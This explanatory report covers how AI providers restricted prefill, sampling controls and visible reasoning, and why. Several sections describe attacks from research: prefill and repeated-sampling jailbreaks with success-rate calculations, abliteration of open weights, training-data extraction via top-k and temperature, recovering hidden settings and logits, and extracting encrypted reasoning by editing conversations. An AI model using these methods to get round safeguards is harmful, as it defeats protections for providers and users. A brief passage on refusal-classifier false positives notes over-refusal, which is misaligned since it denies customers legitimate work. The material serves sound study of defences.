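The losses in the last column follow from how the replacements work, and Anthropic does not report measuring them. An instruction only changes the probabilities of the first words, which a prefill fixed. When Claude continues a cut-off answer, it may therefore repeat a phrase or start a new sentence, and a program that joins the two parts has to allow for that. If the delay is acceptable, Anthropic suggests sending the original request again.

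Later changes weakened one of these replacements. For classification, the prompting guide suggests a tool, which is a function that Claude calls, in this case with values from a list of valid labels. Developers could once require Claude to call a particular tool, but Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, rejects that setting, and so does Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Developers can still ensure that a tool call matches the schema, but they have to ask for the call in the prompt, and Claude may answer in ordinary text instead, a problem that structured outputs do not have.

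### What broke

Some of the software that failed after the change does not appear to have used prefill on purpose. The API rejects any request that ends with an assistant message, and programs that manage long conversations sometimes send such requests.

Agno, which makes software for building AI agents, reports in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) that conversations ending with an assistant turn had led to malformed requests or failed without a visible error. In April, two months after the release of Opus 4.6, Agno began automatically adding a user message to the end of these conversations. This prevents the error but starts a new turn, so Claude replies to the added message instead of continuing the old text.

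Other users received the error through products built on Claude. In *Discourse AI*, a thread about an AI bot for the Discourse forum software, a user reported that the bot worked with Claude 4.5 but failed with 4.6. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, a Databricks customer, cormierjohn, reported the same behaviour with Opus 4.7 and asked whether it was a known limitation. In *Bug*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a subscriber to one of Google's AI plans reported the error. Another participant avoided it by sending a short message such as "continue" after each long answer.

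These reports show that the change affected people who could not fix the request themselves, but not how many. The error message clearly states that the conversation must end with a user message, so most of these failures needed only a small repair. Exact continuation, however, has no full substitute.

### Where prefill is still available

Anthropic still accepts prefill, but only on less capable models that predate the 4.6 generation. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, is still on the company's list of current models.

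Dotsinski and Eustratiadis note that several companies that host other models also offer prefill. So does vLLM, a program that organizations use to run models on their own servers. A contributor, matteoserva (2025), added prefill to the OpenAI-style interface of llama.cpp, another popular program for running downloaded models, in *Prefilling assistant message in openai compatible API*.

A company that hosts a downloadable model could reject prefills on its own servers or check answers with a separate filter, which works regardless of how the answer began. Neither measure affects someone who downloads the weights and runs the model on their own computer. The computer builds the token sequence and generates one token at a time, so the user can add words to the start of the answer with a few lines of code. Removing prefill from llama.cpp or vLLM would not prevent this, because users can change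 those programs.

The developer of a downloadable model therefore has to build any defence into the model. Qi and colleagues proposed training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, so that the model learns to refuse at any point in an answer. GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next Thinking partially resisted prefill attacks, which suggests that a model can learn to recover from a harmful opening, at least while it is reasoning. Struppek and colleagues regard this as real progress, but each model they tested failed against at least one strategy.

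Even complete resistance to prefill would not secure a model whose weights are public, because an attacker can edit the weights to remove the tendency to refuse, which is called abliteration. In the FAR.AI study, the edited version of Qwen3-Next Thinking gave harmful answers to 78.2% of requests without any prefill, compared with 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98.3% for GPT-OSS 120B.

The edited models also sometimes gave attackers better answers. When Struppek and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compare answers for clarity, completeness and depth, it chose those from the edited Qwen3-Next models over those obtained with prefill 86% to 92% of the time. For GPT-OSS, it chose the prefill answers 87% of the time. Training a model to resist prefill would make misuse less convenient for people who cannot edit weights or find an edited copy, but edited copies are often available to download.

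## Temperature and other sampling controls

Temperature, top-p and top-k change only how the server samples each token, whereas a prefill changes the text that the model continues. These sampling controls still help an attacker who can send the same request many times, because a model that refuses 98 out of 100 attempts complies with the other two.

### Asking again at a higher temperature

Suppose a model has two possible responses to a harmful request, with a logit of 4 for refusing and 0 for complying. At temperature 1, the probability of complying is

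e⁰ / (e⁴ + e⁰) = 1.8%

If a model is choosing between two tokens with logits of 4 and 0, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 halves the logits and raises the less likely token's probability from 1.8% to 11.9%. If each try is independent and succeeds with probability p, an attacker who tries n times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Temperature | Chance of complying on one try | Chance of at least one success in 20 tries |
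|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 30% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 92% |

At temperature 1, the attacker would need about 140 tries to reach 92%. A provider that fixes the temperature at 1 therefore forces the attacker to make seven times as many tries but does not prevent the attack.

Top-p sampling can prevent compliance in this example. At temperature 1, refusal has a probability of 98.2%, so a top-p of 0.9 keeps only the refusal, and no number of tries will produce anything else. At temperature 2, the probability of refusal falls to 88.1%, below the 0.9 cutoff, so top-p keeps compliance as well. Top-k sampling with k = 2 keeps both responses at every temperature. A caller who controls these settings can choose ones that keep compliance possible.

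Real models choose among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, and a high temperature makes both compliance and nonsense more likely. Attack success rates on real models therefore do not necessarily rise with temperature as they do here.

### What decoding settings do to refusals

Huang and colleagues drew attention to this weakness in their 2023 paper *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*. They tested 11 open models from the Llama 2, Vicuna, Falcon and MPT families, and raised the rate of harmful answers to more than 95% on some of them by trying many sampling settings. On Llama 2 13B Chat they reported 89%, compared with 31% for GCG, the attack that adds an optimized string to the request. As a defence, they proposed safety training on answers generated under many settings, which lowered the attack's success rate in their test from 95% to 69%.

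Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the comparison with GCG was unfair. Huang and colleagues drew eight answers at each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per request, and used a scoring model to pick the best one. GCG got only one answer per request. A request that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

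Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, drawing 49 answers to each of 100 requests at every setting. The average success rate of a single answer stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, k and p.

Both results can hold because temperature changes how success is spread across requests. For example, an attacker might have ten requests. At a low temperature, two always succeed and eight never do. At a high temperature, each succeeds 20% of the time. The average success rate is 20% in both cases, but after 49 tries at each request, the attacker has answers to two requests at the low temperature and almost certainly to all ten at the high one.

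*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trade-off for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper counts how many harmful requests, sent without a jailbreak, succeed within a given number of tries.

| Temperature | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | – | – | – |
| 0.7 | 12% | 31% | 44% | 61% |
| 1.0 | 12% | 31% | 56% | 71% |

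The best temperature for an attacker depends on the number of tries. It is zero for one try and 1.0 for a thousand. Answers became less coherent at higher temperatures, which limits how far an attacker can raise the setting.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B switched between refusing and complying rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Yet across the four models in the study, compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. The researchers suggest that some high-temperature answers were too incoherent to count as help.

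The choice between top-k and top-p also affects how many requests can get an unsafe answer. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) describes a search for unsafe answers that Llama 3.1 8B could produce under each setting. With k at 5, 10 or 20, the search found an unsafe answer for more than 90% of requests, notably more than with top-p at 0.8 or 0.9. As in the two-response example, top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens even when the model gives nearly all the probability to a refusal.

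Repeated sampling is a strong attack by itself. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at temperature 2, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods reported an 88% success rate for the best one, the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues, though with a different judge. The 83% overstates the danger because many of the 160 requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

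### Extracting training data

When an attacker tries to extract a passage from the training data, the model may rank the right word second or third at several points, and a wrong choice at any of them spoils the copy. Liu and colleagues use a standard based on the average number of requests needed to obtain a protected passage. They worked out how much an attacker could benefit from controlling the sampling.

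Let r be the correct token's rank in the model's output distribution, where r = 1 is the most likely token. The attacker sets top-k to r, which removes every less likely token, and then raises the temperature until the remaining r tokens are about equally likely. The correct token then has a probability of about 1/r. No combination of top-k and temperature can raise it above 1/r, because the tokens ranked above it are always at least as likely.

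In the restaurant example, "negative" ranks third, with a probability of 3.5%. Setting k = 3 and a very high temperature raises that probability to nearly 33%. Both settings are necessary with a real vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, because a high temperature alone would push every token's probability towards 1 in 100,000.

For a passage of l tokens, the highest possible chance of success on one try is the product

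1/r₁ × 1/r₂ × … × 1/r_l

If 40 tokens of a 50-token passage rank first and 10 rank second, the product is (1/2)^10, or 1/1,024. The attacker then needs 1,024 tries on average, so b, the base-2 logarithm of the number of tries, is 10. If every token ranks first, b is zero, and one request at temperature zero returns the passage.

No real attacker could reach this limit, because they would have to know the rank of each token and change the settings at every step. The limit is still useful to a provider because it does not depend on guessing which settings an attacker will choose. It also takes little computation, since one pass through the text gives all the ranks.

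Liu and colleagues tested open models instead of commercial APIs so they could control how many probabilities the attacker saw. They trained GPT-2 Small further on emails from the energy company Enron, and they tested Llama 3.1 8B on web pages and books. Different passages needed different settings, because the same small k that concentrated probability on the right tokens for one passage excluded a necessary token for another.

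Fixing k in top-k sampling can protect text from extraction. In one result, with k fixed at 40, only about 1.5% of 50-token passages from web pages were extractable, even with 100,000 tries each. The rest either contained a token ranked below 40th or were too unlikely as a whole to appear in that many tries. A caller who can raise k can make the excluded tokens available again, which more tries at the fixed setting cannot do.

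Searching for a better prompt helped much less than choosing the right settings. An optimized prompt took hundreds of times as many queries to build and barely outperformed the 50 tokens that originally preceded the passage. Repetitive text, such as form emails, was especially easy to extract. Some passages outside the training data were also easy to obtain.

At b = 32, which means within about 4.3 billion requests, an attacker could extract 20% of the passages from the books using the original Llama model. Sending that many requests would take nearly ten months at 10,000 a minute. Training the model to follow instructions, and then to avoid repeating its training data, reduced the extractable share to 0.4%. Limiting the probabilities the API returned reduced it further, to 0.03%.

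The last reduction is less certain than it looks, because the calculation uses the 1/r chance only when the correct token appears in the list of visible probabilities. Otherwise, it uses the token's ordinary probability. But a caller can set k without seeing any probabilities. An attacker who guessed k = 40 for a token ranked 30th could still raise its chance to about 1 in 40. Hiding probabilities makes it harder for attackers to choose useful settings, but the provider has to fix the settings to stop them from choosing at all.

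### Recovering hidden settings and logits

Attackers can also steal sampling settings. Many companies build writing tools on another company's model and choose the temperature, top-k and top-p themselves. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (Naseh, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) estimates that testing nine combinations with human raters could cost $63,000, and shows that a competitor could work out the chosen settings for a few dollars.

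The competitor needs the model's original probabilities for two tokens, p₁ and p₂, which may come from the API's log-probabilities or from a copy of the same base model. They send one prompt thousands of times and count how often each token appears, which gives the final probabilities, q₁ and q₂. The temperature is then

T = ln(p₁/p₂) / ln(q₁/q₂)

In the restaurant example, the original gap between "positive" and "negative" is 3. If they appear 547 and 122 times in 1,000 answers, the logarithm of the ratio between these counts is 1.5, so the temperature is 3 / 1.5 = 2. Top-k and top-p do not affect this calculation, because they rescale both probabilities by the same factor.

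To find k, the competitor counts how many different tokens ever appear. To find p, they divide a token's original probability by its final one, after allowing for temperature. This gives the total probability of the tokens the server kept, which is usually slightly more than p. With only three tokens, the difference can be large. For example, a top-p of 0.9 keeps "positive" and "mixed", so the estimate would be 96.4%.

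Naseh and colleagues estimated temperature to within roughly 0.01 of the true value using about 10,000 requests. The number needed to find k ranged from 700 for k = 30 to 20,000 for k = 100 with a low temperature. The most complicated case, with top-k and top-p together, took about 400,000 short requests, which would have cost between $0.80 and $40, depending on which of the four versions of GPT-3 was used. The researchers tested settings they had chosen themselves and did not attack a real product. Their proposed defence shifted the estimates by about 0.1 on average with little effect on the text. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023), however, concludes that hiding such settings seems infeasible.

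A caller who knows the temperature can use the same formula in reverse to find the gap between two logits. This is one way unconstrained temperature and top-k could leak logits, a possibility Carlini and colleagues raised but did not test. At a high temperature, top-k keeps the rest of the vocabulary from crowding out the tokens the caller wants to count. The caller could also raise k one step at a time and note when a token first appears, which reveals its rank.

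Counting sampled tokens is a slow way to measure the gap between two logits. At temperature 2, measuring the gap to within about 0.01 requires the rarer token to appear about 40,000 times. The best text-only attack with logit bias needed only a few requests per logit and was far more precise. Sampling controls would be a poor substitute for logit bias in recovering a model's last layer, though they could be enough to compare a few likely answers.

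### What Anthropic and OpenAI accept now

Claude Opus 4.7, dated April 16, 2026 in AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*, was the first Claude model to reject changes to all three of temperature, top-p and top-k. Setting any of them to a non-default value returns an error, according to Anthropic's migration guide. The same applies to Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The sampling control that Liu and colleagues list for Claude therefore exists only on older models.

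OpenAI's rules on sampling settings depend on the model and on whether it reasons. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer who tried a temperature of 0.1 on a GPT-5 model got the message "Only the default (1) value is supported". Another developer found that gpt-5-chat-latest, a version for ordinary chat, accepted both temperature and top-p.

Later models accept these settings when the caller turns reasoning off, the same condition that applies to log-probabilities. Developers have had to work out the details by testing. *Request for Compatibility Matrix* includes a user-made table in which GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p because its reasoning is off by default. According to *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, GPT-5.4 also accepts a temperature setting when the request does not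 mention reasoning, but GPT-5.5 does not, because its default is different. If the same rule applies to GPT-6 Astra, which has no option to turn reasoning off, callers cannot change its temperature.

Neither Anthropic's guide nor OpenAI's error message gives a reason for the change. A technical explanation is plausible for OpenAI, because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and a temperature that suits a short reply could derail a long chain of reasoning. OpenAI accepts the settings again when reasoning is off, which fits that explanation. The explanation fits Anthropic less well, because Opus 4.7 rejects the settings even when it answers without thinking. The companies may have wanted to make jailbreaks or data extraction harder, but neither has said so.

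Attackers lose some efficiency when they can't set the temperature, but they can still send a request many times at the default, or make small random changes to its wording to get more varied answers.

### What customers lost

Some programs stopped working because they sent a temperature with every request. In *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, a thread on Cursor's forum, the company acknowledged that its code editor was still sending the setting to Opus 4.7 through Amazon's Bedrock service. Removing the setting from the request fixes the problem. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Python library no longer defines the three settings, so old code that uses them fails before it sends a request.

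OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the settings instead of returning an error. This keeps programs running, but a customer who had chosen a low temperature for consistent answers would get the default without any warning.

For classification, the loss of consistency is probably greater. At temperature 1, the model labels the restaurant example "positive" 70.5% of the time and "mixed" 25.9%, so two identical requests would get different labels about 43% of the time. They would nearly always get the same label at temperature zero. If a model reasons before answering, it may assign a much higher probability to one label, so the fixed temperature would matter less.

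Customers who can no longer set temperature to zero have lost a way to reduce variation, but that setting never made answers fully reproducible. Anthropic's developer guide says temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. *The Great Pretender* (2026) reports that some models vary at temperature zero, and Chouldechova and colleagues found occasional differences when they ran Llama 2 with k = 1, which should always select the most likely token. They suspected the cause was low-precision arithmetic and splitting the model across several graphics processors. A tiny rounding difference can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens, after which the rest of the answer may diverge.

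Other customers wanted more variety, such as many story openings or product names from one prompt. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, recommends testing a prompt at several temperatures, choosing the one that suits the task and reporting it. Nobody can follow that advice on a model with a fixed temperature, and settings tuned on an older model do not carry over.

Anthropic recommends using prompts instead of temperature. A customer can ask for twenty different names in one request, which lets the model avoid repeating itself. But an instruction to be varied or consistent has no numerical scale and may work differently on the next model. Anthropic also offers an effort setting with five levels, from low to max, but it doesn't replace temperature because it controls how much work the model puts into an answer and how many tokens it uses. For a more stable label, a customer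 can send the same request several times and take the most common answer, at several times the price.

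## Hidden reasoning and edited conversations

When a model reasons before it answers, the provider must also decide how much of that reasoning to show callers. As with log-probabilities, showing more helps customers check an answer but also helps competitors copy the model.

Suppose a caller asks how many people are eating in a restaurant that has six tables for four and five empty seats.

| What the API returns | In the example |
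|---|---|
| Full reasoning and answer | "Six tables of four make 24 seats. Five are empty, and 24 − 5 = 19." Then 19 |
| Summary and answer | "Counted the seats and subtracted the empty ones." Then 19 |
| Encrypted reasoning and answer | A string of characters the caller can't read, then 19 |
| Answer only | 19 |

Anthropic has moved down this list over time. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy of the full text. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, returns the summary only if callers request it.

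Some customers noticed that the reasoning was missing only when they needed it. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, the blogger patrick (2026) describes opening the logs that Anthropic's coding tool had saved on a local computer and finding a 600-character encrypted signature but no reasoning. Seeing the full text requires an enterprise agreement. Without one, a company can record what its agent read, wrote and did, but not the reasoning behind it.

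### What a student model learns from each level

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies often distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, and CNAS (2026), a US policy research group, notes that OpenAI has offered distillation tools to business customers. Distillation is disputed when the teacher's owner hasn't given permission. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls this practice adversarial and counts the collection of reasoning text among its most urgent forms.

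Probabilities help a student because they show how the teacher ranked the answers it didn't give. In the restaurant review example, the label "positive" tells the student only to make "positive" more likely. The probabilities 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5% also tell it that "mixed" was a reasonable answer and "negative" was not. A common training method adjusts the student to minimize

−(p₁ ln q₁ + p₂ ln q₂ + p₃ ln q₃)

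where the p's are the teacher's probabilities and the q's are the student's. This is smallest when the two sets match. If the teacher returns only a label, the training treats that label's probability as 1 and pushes the student towards certainty. Measuring the 70.5% to within roughly one percentage point from repeated labels would take about 2,000 answers.

Reasoning text helps a student model by breaking a problem into steps. A student that sees only the answer, "19", has to find the calculation that produces it. The full reasoning shows a multiplication that gives 24 and a subtraction that gives 19. The summary names the steps but leaves out the 24.

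Anthropic compared a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning with one trained on summaries of that reasoning. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, and the second scored 71.8%, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Training on the full reasoning therefore reduced the share of failed tasks by almost a third, from 28.2% to 19.6%.

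The summaries gave less protection when the student was weaker to begin with. A student that already scored 70% learned very little from them, but one that started at 50% learned about 70% as much as it did from the full reasoning.

OpenAI found a gap in the same direction. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that student models trained on exact reasoning for coding and defensive security work outperformed those trained on summaries. Both companies were explaining why they hide reasoning, so they had an interest in this result, but a summary is unlikely to teach as much as the full reasoning.

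Probabilities help less consistently. In Nie and colleagues' mathematics experiment, copies learned much more from written solutions than from complete probability distributions.

### The dispute over Chinese models

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a per-account usage limit might not have caught them. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and said Moonshot had later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

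OpenAI described a similar campaign in September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It dated the earliest activity to the first week of July and said the target was "protected reasoning", the record of a model's work that OpenAI withholds from callers.

Three US security agencies made the accusation official on September 8 in an advisory naming six Chinese companies, according to The Next Web. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, Reuters reported in November. Anthropic also calls it a widely used and legitimate training method. The disagreement is therefore more about using distillation on another company's model without permission than about the technique itself.

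Observers also disagree about how much distillation explains the progress of Chinese models. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap with American models has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The cybersecurity executive Dmitri Alperovitch, quoted by Just Security, calls it "part of the reason" for their rapid progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of the benefit as the central question raised by Anthropic's accusations. The number of exchanges isn't enough to measure that benefit, because it doesn't show how good the Chinese models would have been without them.

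US officials threatened sanctions, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in July that technology could also address the problem (Semafor, *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, 2026). But in April, Toner (2026) had told the US Senate that AI companies had had mixed success in detecting and preventing misuse, and that they have to balance prevention against easy access to their products.

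### How preserved thinking works

Anthropic's main technical change, called preserved thinking, concerns thinking blocks, the encrypted records of Claude's reasoning that the API returns with an answer. In a multi-turn conversation, the developer's program normally resends everything with each request, including the system prompt, tool descriptions, earlier messages and thinking blocks. Returning the thinking blocks lets Claude build on its earlier reasoning.

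The encryption stops the caller from reading a block, but Claude has to be able to read it, and the caller controls the text around it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a user who edited the conversation preceding a block could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the people behind the July campaign exploited a related weakness by manipulating their interactions with the model, without needing to break OpenAI's encryption.

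Starting with Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, 2026, the API checks whether the system prompt, the tools or any message before a thinking block has changed since Claude produced the block. Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant about refunds and then about delivery, and Claude produces one thinking block for each question. If the shop's program later shortens the refund question, both blocks fail the check because both come after that question. If the program changes only the delivery question, only the second block fails. Adding a new question at the end affects neither block.

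Where Anthropic enforces the check, the API returns an error by default when it finds a mismatch. Developers can instead have the API drop the failed blocks, so that Claude answers without that part of its earlier reasoning. The response then lists the dropped blocks.

Anthropic began enforcement with accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, because it saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. In November it extended enforcement to every account, but only on its two newest models.

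| Model | Released in 2026 | Accounts that cannot edit earlier turns | Block works only in the account that created it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1 | New accounts | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | New accounts | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 28 | New accounts | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 7 | New accounts | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | All accounts | Yes |

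An older account can still edit conversations on the first four models in the table without getting an error, unless its owner opts in to enforcement. With Fable 5.1, for example, Claude still receives the failed block unchanged. Anthropic lets developers log these mismatches to find edits made by their own programs before moving to a model that rejects them.

The rule in the last column makes an exception for linked accounts, such as those belonging to the same parent organization. If any other account sends the block, the API drops it without returning an error. Anthropic says this keeps the reasoning private if someone shares or leaks a transcript, and makes it harder for distillers to move transcripts to a new account after Anthropic bans the old one. On most recent models, the API can also ignore blocks from an account that is no longer in good standing.

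Some models also cannot read blocks produced by other models. Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read Fable 5.1's blocks, for instance, so a conversation that switches from Fable to Opus continues without Fable's reasoning. That reasoning becomes available again if the conversation switches back, provided the developer's program has kept the blocks. Anthropic says it restricts such transfers because less capable models have weaker safeguards.

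### What developers had to change

Programs edit old messages for many ordinary reasons. Anthropic thinks the most common problem will be compaction, in which a program replaces the early part of a long conversation with a summary to save space. This changes the text before every later thinking block, so they all fail the check.

Reminders cause the same problem. A program might add "answer in French" to the latest message and delete it on the next turn to keep the conversation short. Adding or removing a tool partway through a session also counts as an edit.

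Anthropic offers a replacement for each of these, many of them still in beta:

| What the program used to do | What Anthropic offers instead |
|---|---|
| Replace early messages with its own summary | Have the API write the summary, keeping recent turns word for word |
| Insert a reminder and later delete it | A system message that applies to one turn and then stays in the history at no token cost |
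| Edit the list of tools | A message later in the conversation that adds or removes a tool |
| Change Claude's effort level for the whole conversation | A message that changes the level for later turns |

The API's own summaries work because, under certain conditions, the thinking blocks in recent turns stay valid after a summary replaces the older turns. Since September 14, developers have been able to request a summary on demand and let the API prepare it in the background. But availability differs between Anthropic's own API and the cloud platforms that resell Claude.

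Removing private information is harder to accommodate. If a developer deletes a password that a customer pasted into a conversation, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* guide advises also deleting every thinking block after that point. Claude then has to continue without that reasoning.

Letting the API drop failed blocks is the quickest fix, but Anthropic recommends it only temporarily because it can greatly increase the number of output tokens. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Sending back a 10,000-token block costs 4 cents, or a fifth of a cent if the API has the conversation cached. Having Claude write the same amount of reasoning again costs 20 cents and takes longer.

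Leaving the conversation history unedited can save money, because the API can reuse more of its cache. Users of Anthropic's own applications, such as Claude Code, don't have to change anything.

### Forced tool use and other limits on Claude Opus 5.5

Some restrictions introduced at the same time may be unrelated to distillation, such as the removal of forced tool use, first in Fable 5.1 and then in Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

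These models accept only "auto", which lets Claude decide whether to call a tool, and "none", which prevents it. So developers have to ask for a tool call in the prompt, or use structured outputs if they need a guaranteed format.

Anthropic gives no reason for ending forced tool use. A technical reason is plausible. Forcing a call fixes a choice the model might otherwise make by reasoning, and callers can't turn reasoning off on Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. But that doesn't fully explain the change, because Sonnet 5.5 also rejects forced calls, and callers can turn off its reasoning before the answer.

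Opus 5.5 also returns the short notes it writes between tool calls in thinking blocks, whose text is empty by default. An application that used these notes as progress updates shows users none during long tasks until its developer changes a setting. Anthropic does not give a security reason for this either.

Opus 5.5 may also decline requests that press it to reproduce its internal reasoning, and the API labels these refusals "reasoning_extraction". On September 24, Anthropic resumed charging for them even when Claude has written nothing. According to 许, the classifier behind these refusals wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests. That could still mean hundreds of mistaken refusals per million legitimate requests, and customers would pay for them.

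### How OpenAI and Google handle reasoning

By 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic typically gave API callers a short summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. OpenAI has since adopted a check much like Anthropic's. If a caller edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API drops the reasoning that came after it and still processes the request, whereas Anthropic's API returns an error by default. OpenAI's approach breaks fewer programs, but a developer may not notice that the model has lost part of its earlier reasoning.

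OpenAI also screens outputs for leaked reasoning before they reach the caller. According to O'Shei, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra in OpenAI's internal tests. Even at the lower rate, 1,000 attempts would succeed about twice, so OpenAI also needs to detect accounts that keep trying. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes using these safeguards alongside investigations of coordinated campaigns.

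O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them. The first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions often appears in its reasoning, and a customer who notices early can stop the agent before it does damage. Outside evaluators have a similar need. A summary may be enough to catch an obvious problem, but the customer has to trust that it includes the important part.

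### Whether hiding reasoning stops distillation

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) provides the best evidence that hiding reasoning makes distillation harder. It describes early evidence that new defences had reduced the data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, specifies that this data is reasoning tokens.

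The improvement can't be attributed to preserved thinking alone, because Anthropic had also introduced classifiers, stricter limits on accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning, and faster bans, some within two hours of an attack. It had banned tens of thousands of accounts. The estimate also covers only extraction that Anthropic could detect.

A 99% reduction in stolen reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce what a student learns by 99%. The student in Anthropic's test scored 71.8% with summaries, and distillers can still collect final answers, which for a programming task include the finished code. They can also try to reconstruct the missing reasoning. Researchers have trained models to write detailed reasoning from a final answer, with or without a summary, and students trained on the results improved substantially. The reconstruction can be useful for training without matching the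 original word for word.

Distillers can also switch to a less protected model, so Anthropic argues that other companies should adopt similar defences. Those companies have a financial reason not to, because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic.

Some researchers have looked for a version of the reasoning that people can use but student models can't easily learn from. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes using a small additional model to remove the original model's remarks to itself and reorder its intermediate conclusions. In the paper's tests, this consistently disrupted distillation into student models of different sizes.

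*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) also rewrites the reasoning to make it less useful for training. Its second aim is to embed a watermark that could later show that a student model had learned from the rewritten reasoning.

Rewritten reasoning would give customers more information than a summary or an encrypted block does. But it wouldn't be an exact record of how the model reached its answer, and reordering the conclusions would make it harder for a developer to find the step where an agent first went wrong.

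## What outside auditors and researchers lose

Outside auditors and researchers also depend on what a model API returns and accepts. They check whether a provider is serving the model it advertises, whether the model has changed, and how it responds to attempts at misuse. Much of this work uses the same requests as the attacks, so restrictions meant to stop attackers often affect auditors too.

Customers might want such checks because a provider can save money by answering with a smaller model, or by quantizing the advertised one, which means storing its weights at lower precision (Cai, Shi and colleagues, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025). Models can also get worse by accident. In 2025, infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, *Token-Efficient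 Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026).

### Reading a change from the logits

A model's last layer confines its responses to a small part of the space of possible logits, and Finlayson and colleagues proposed using that part as a signature. In the four-token model used earlier to explain the last-layer attack, the logits of the third and fourth tokens always add up to twice the logit of the first. The response 1, 2, 3, −1 follows this rule because 3 − 1 = 2 × 1. Log-probabilities follow the same rule because the constant subtracted from every logit cancels out. A real model with 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096 has about 96,000 independent rules.

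Suppose the provider adds a hidden prompt that changes the internal vector from (1, 2) to (2, 2). The logits become 2, 2, 4 and 0, which still follow the rule. If the provider instead retrains the last layer and the third token's row changes from (1, 1) to (1, 2), the original vector gives logits of 1, 2, 5 and −1. The last two now add up to 4 instead of 2, so the auditor knows that the last layer has changed.

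| What the auditor finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The same logits | No update |
| New logits that follow the old rules | A new hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left the last layer alone |
| New rules that differ from the old ones by a low-rank change | A low-rank update |
| New rules without that pattern | Full fine-tuning |

The third row refers to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a lightweight form of fine-tuning that adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B, to a weight matrix, W. To recognize a LoRA update, the auditor would have to show that W explains the old responses and W + AB explains the new ones. Finlayson and colleagues left finding an efficient way to do this to later work. Developers can also apply LoRA only to a model's attention layers, which leaves the last layer unchanged and makes the update look like a new hidden prompt.

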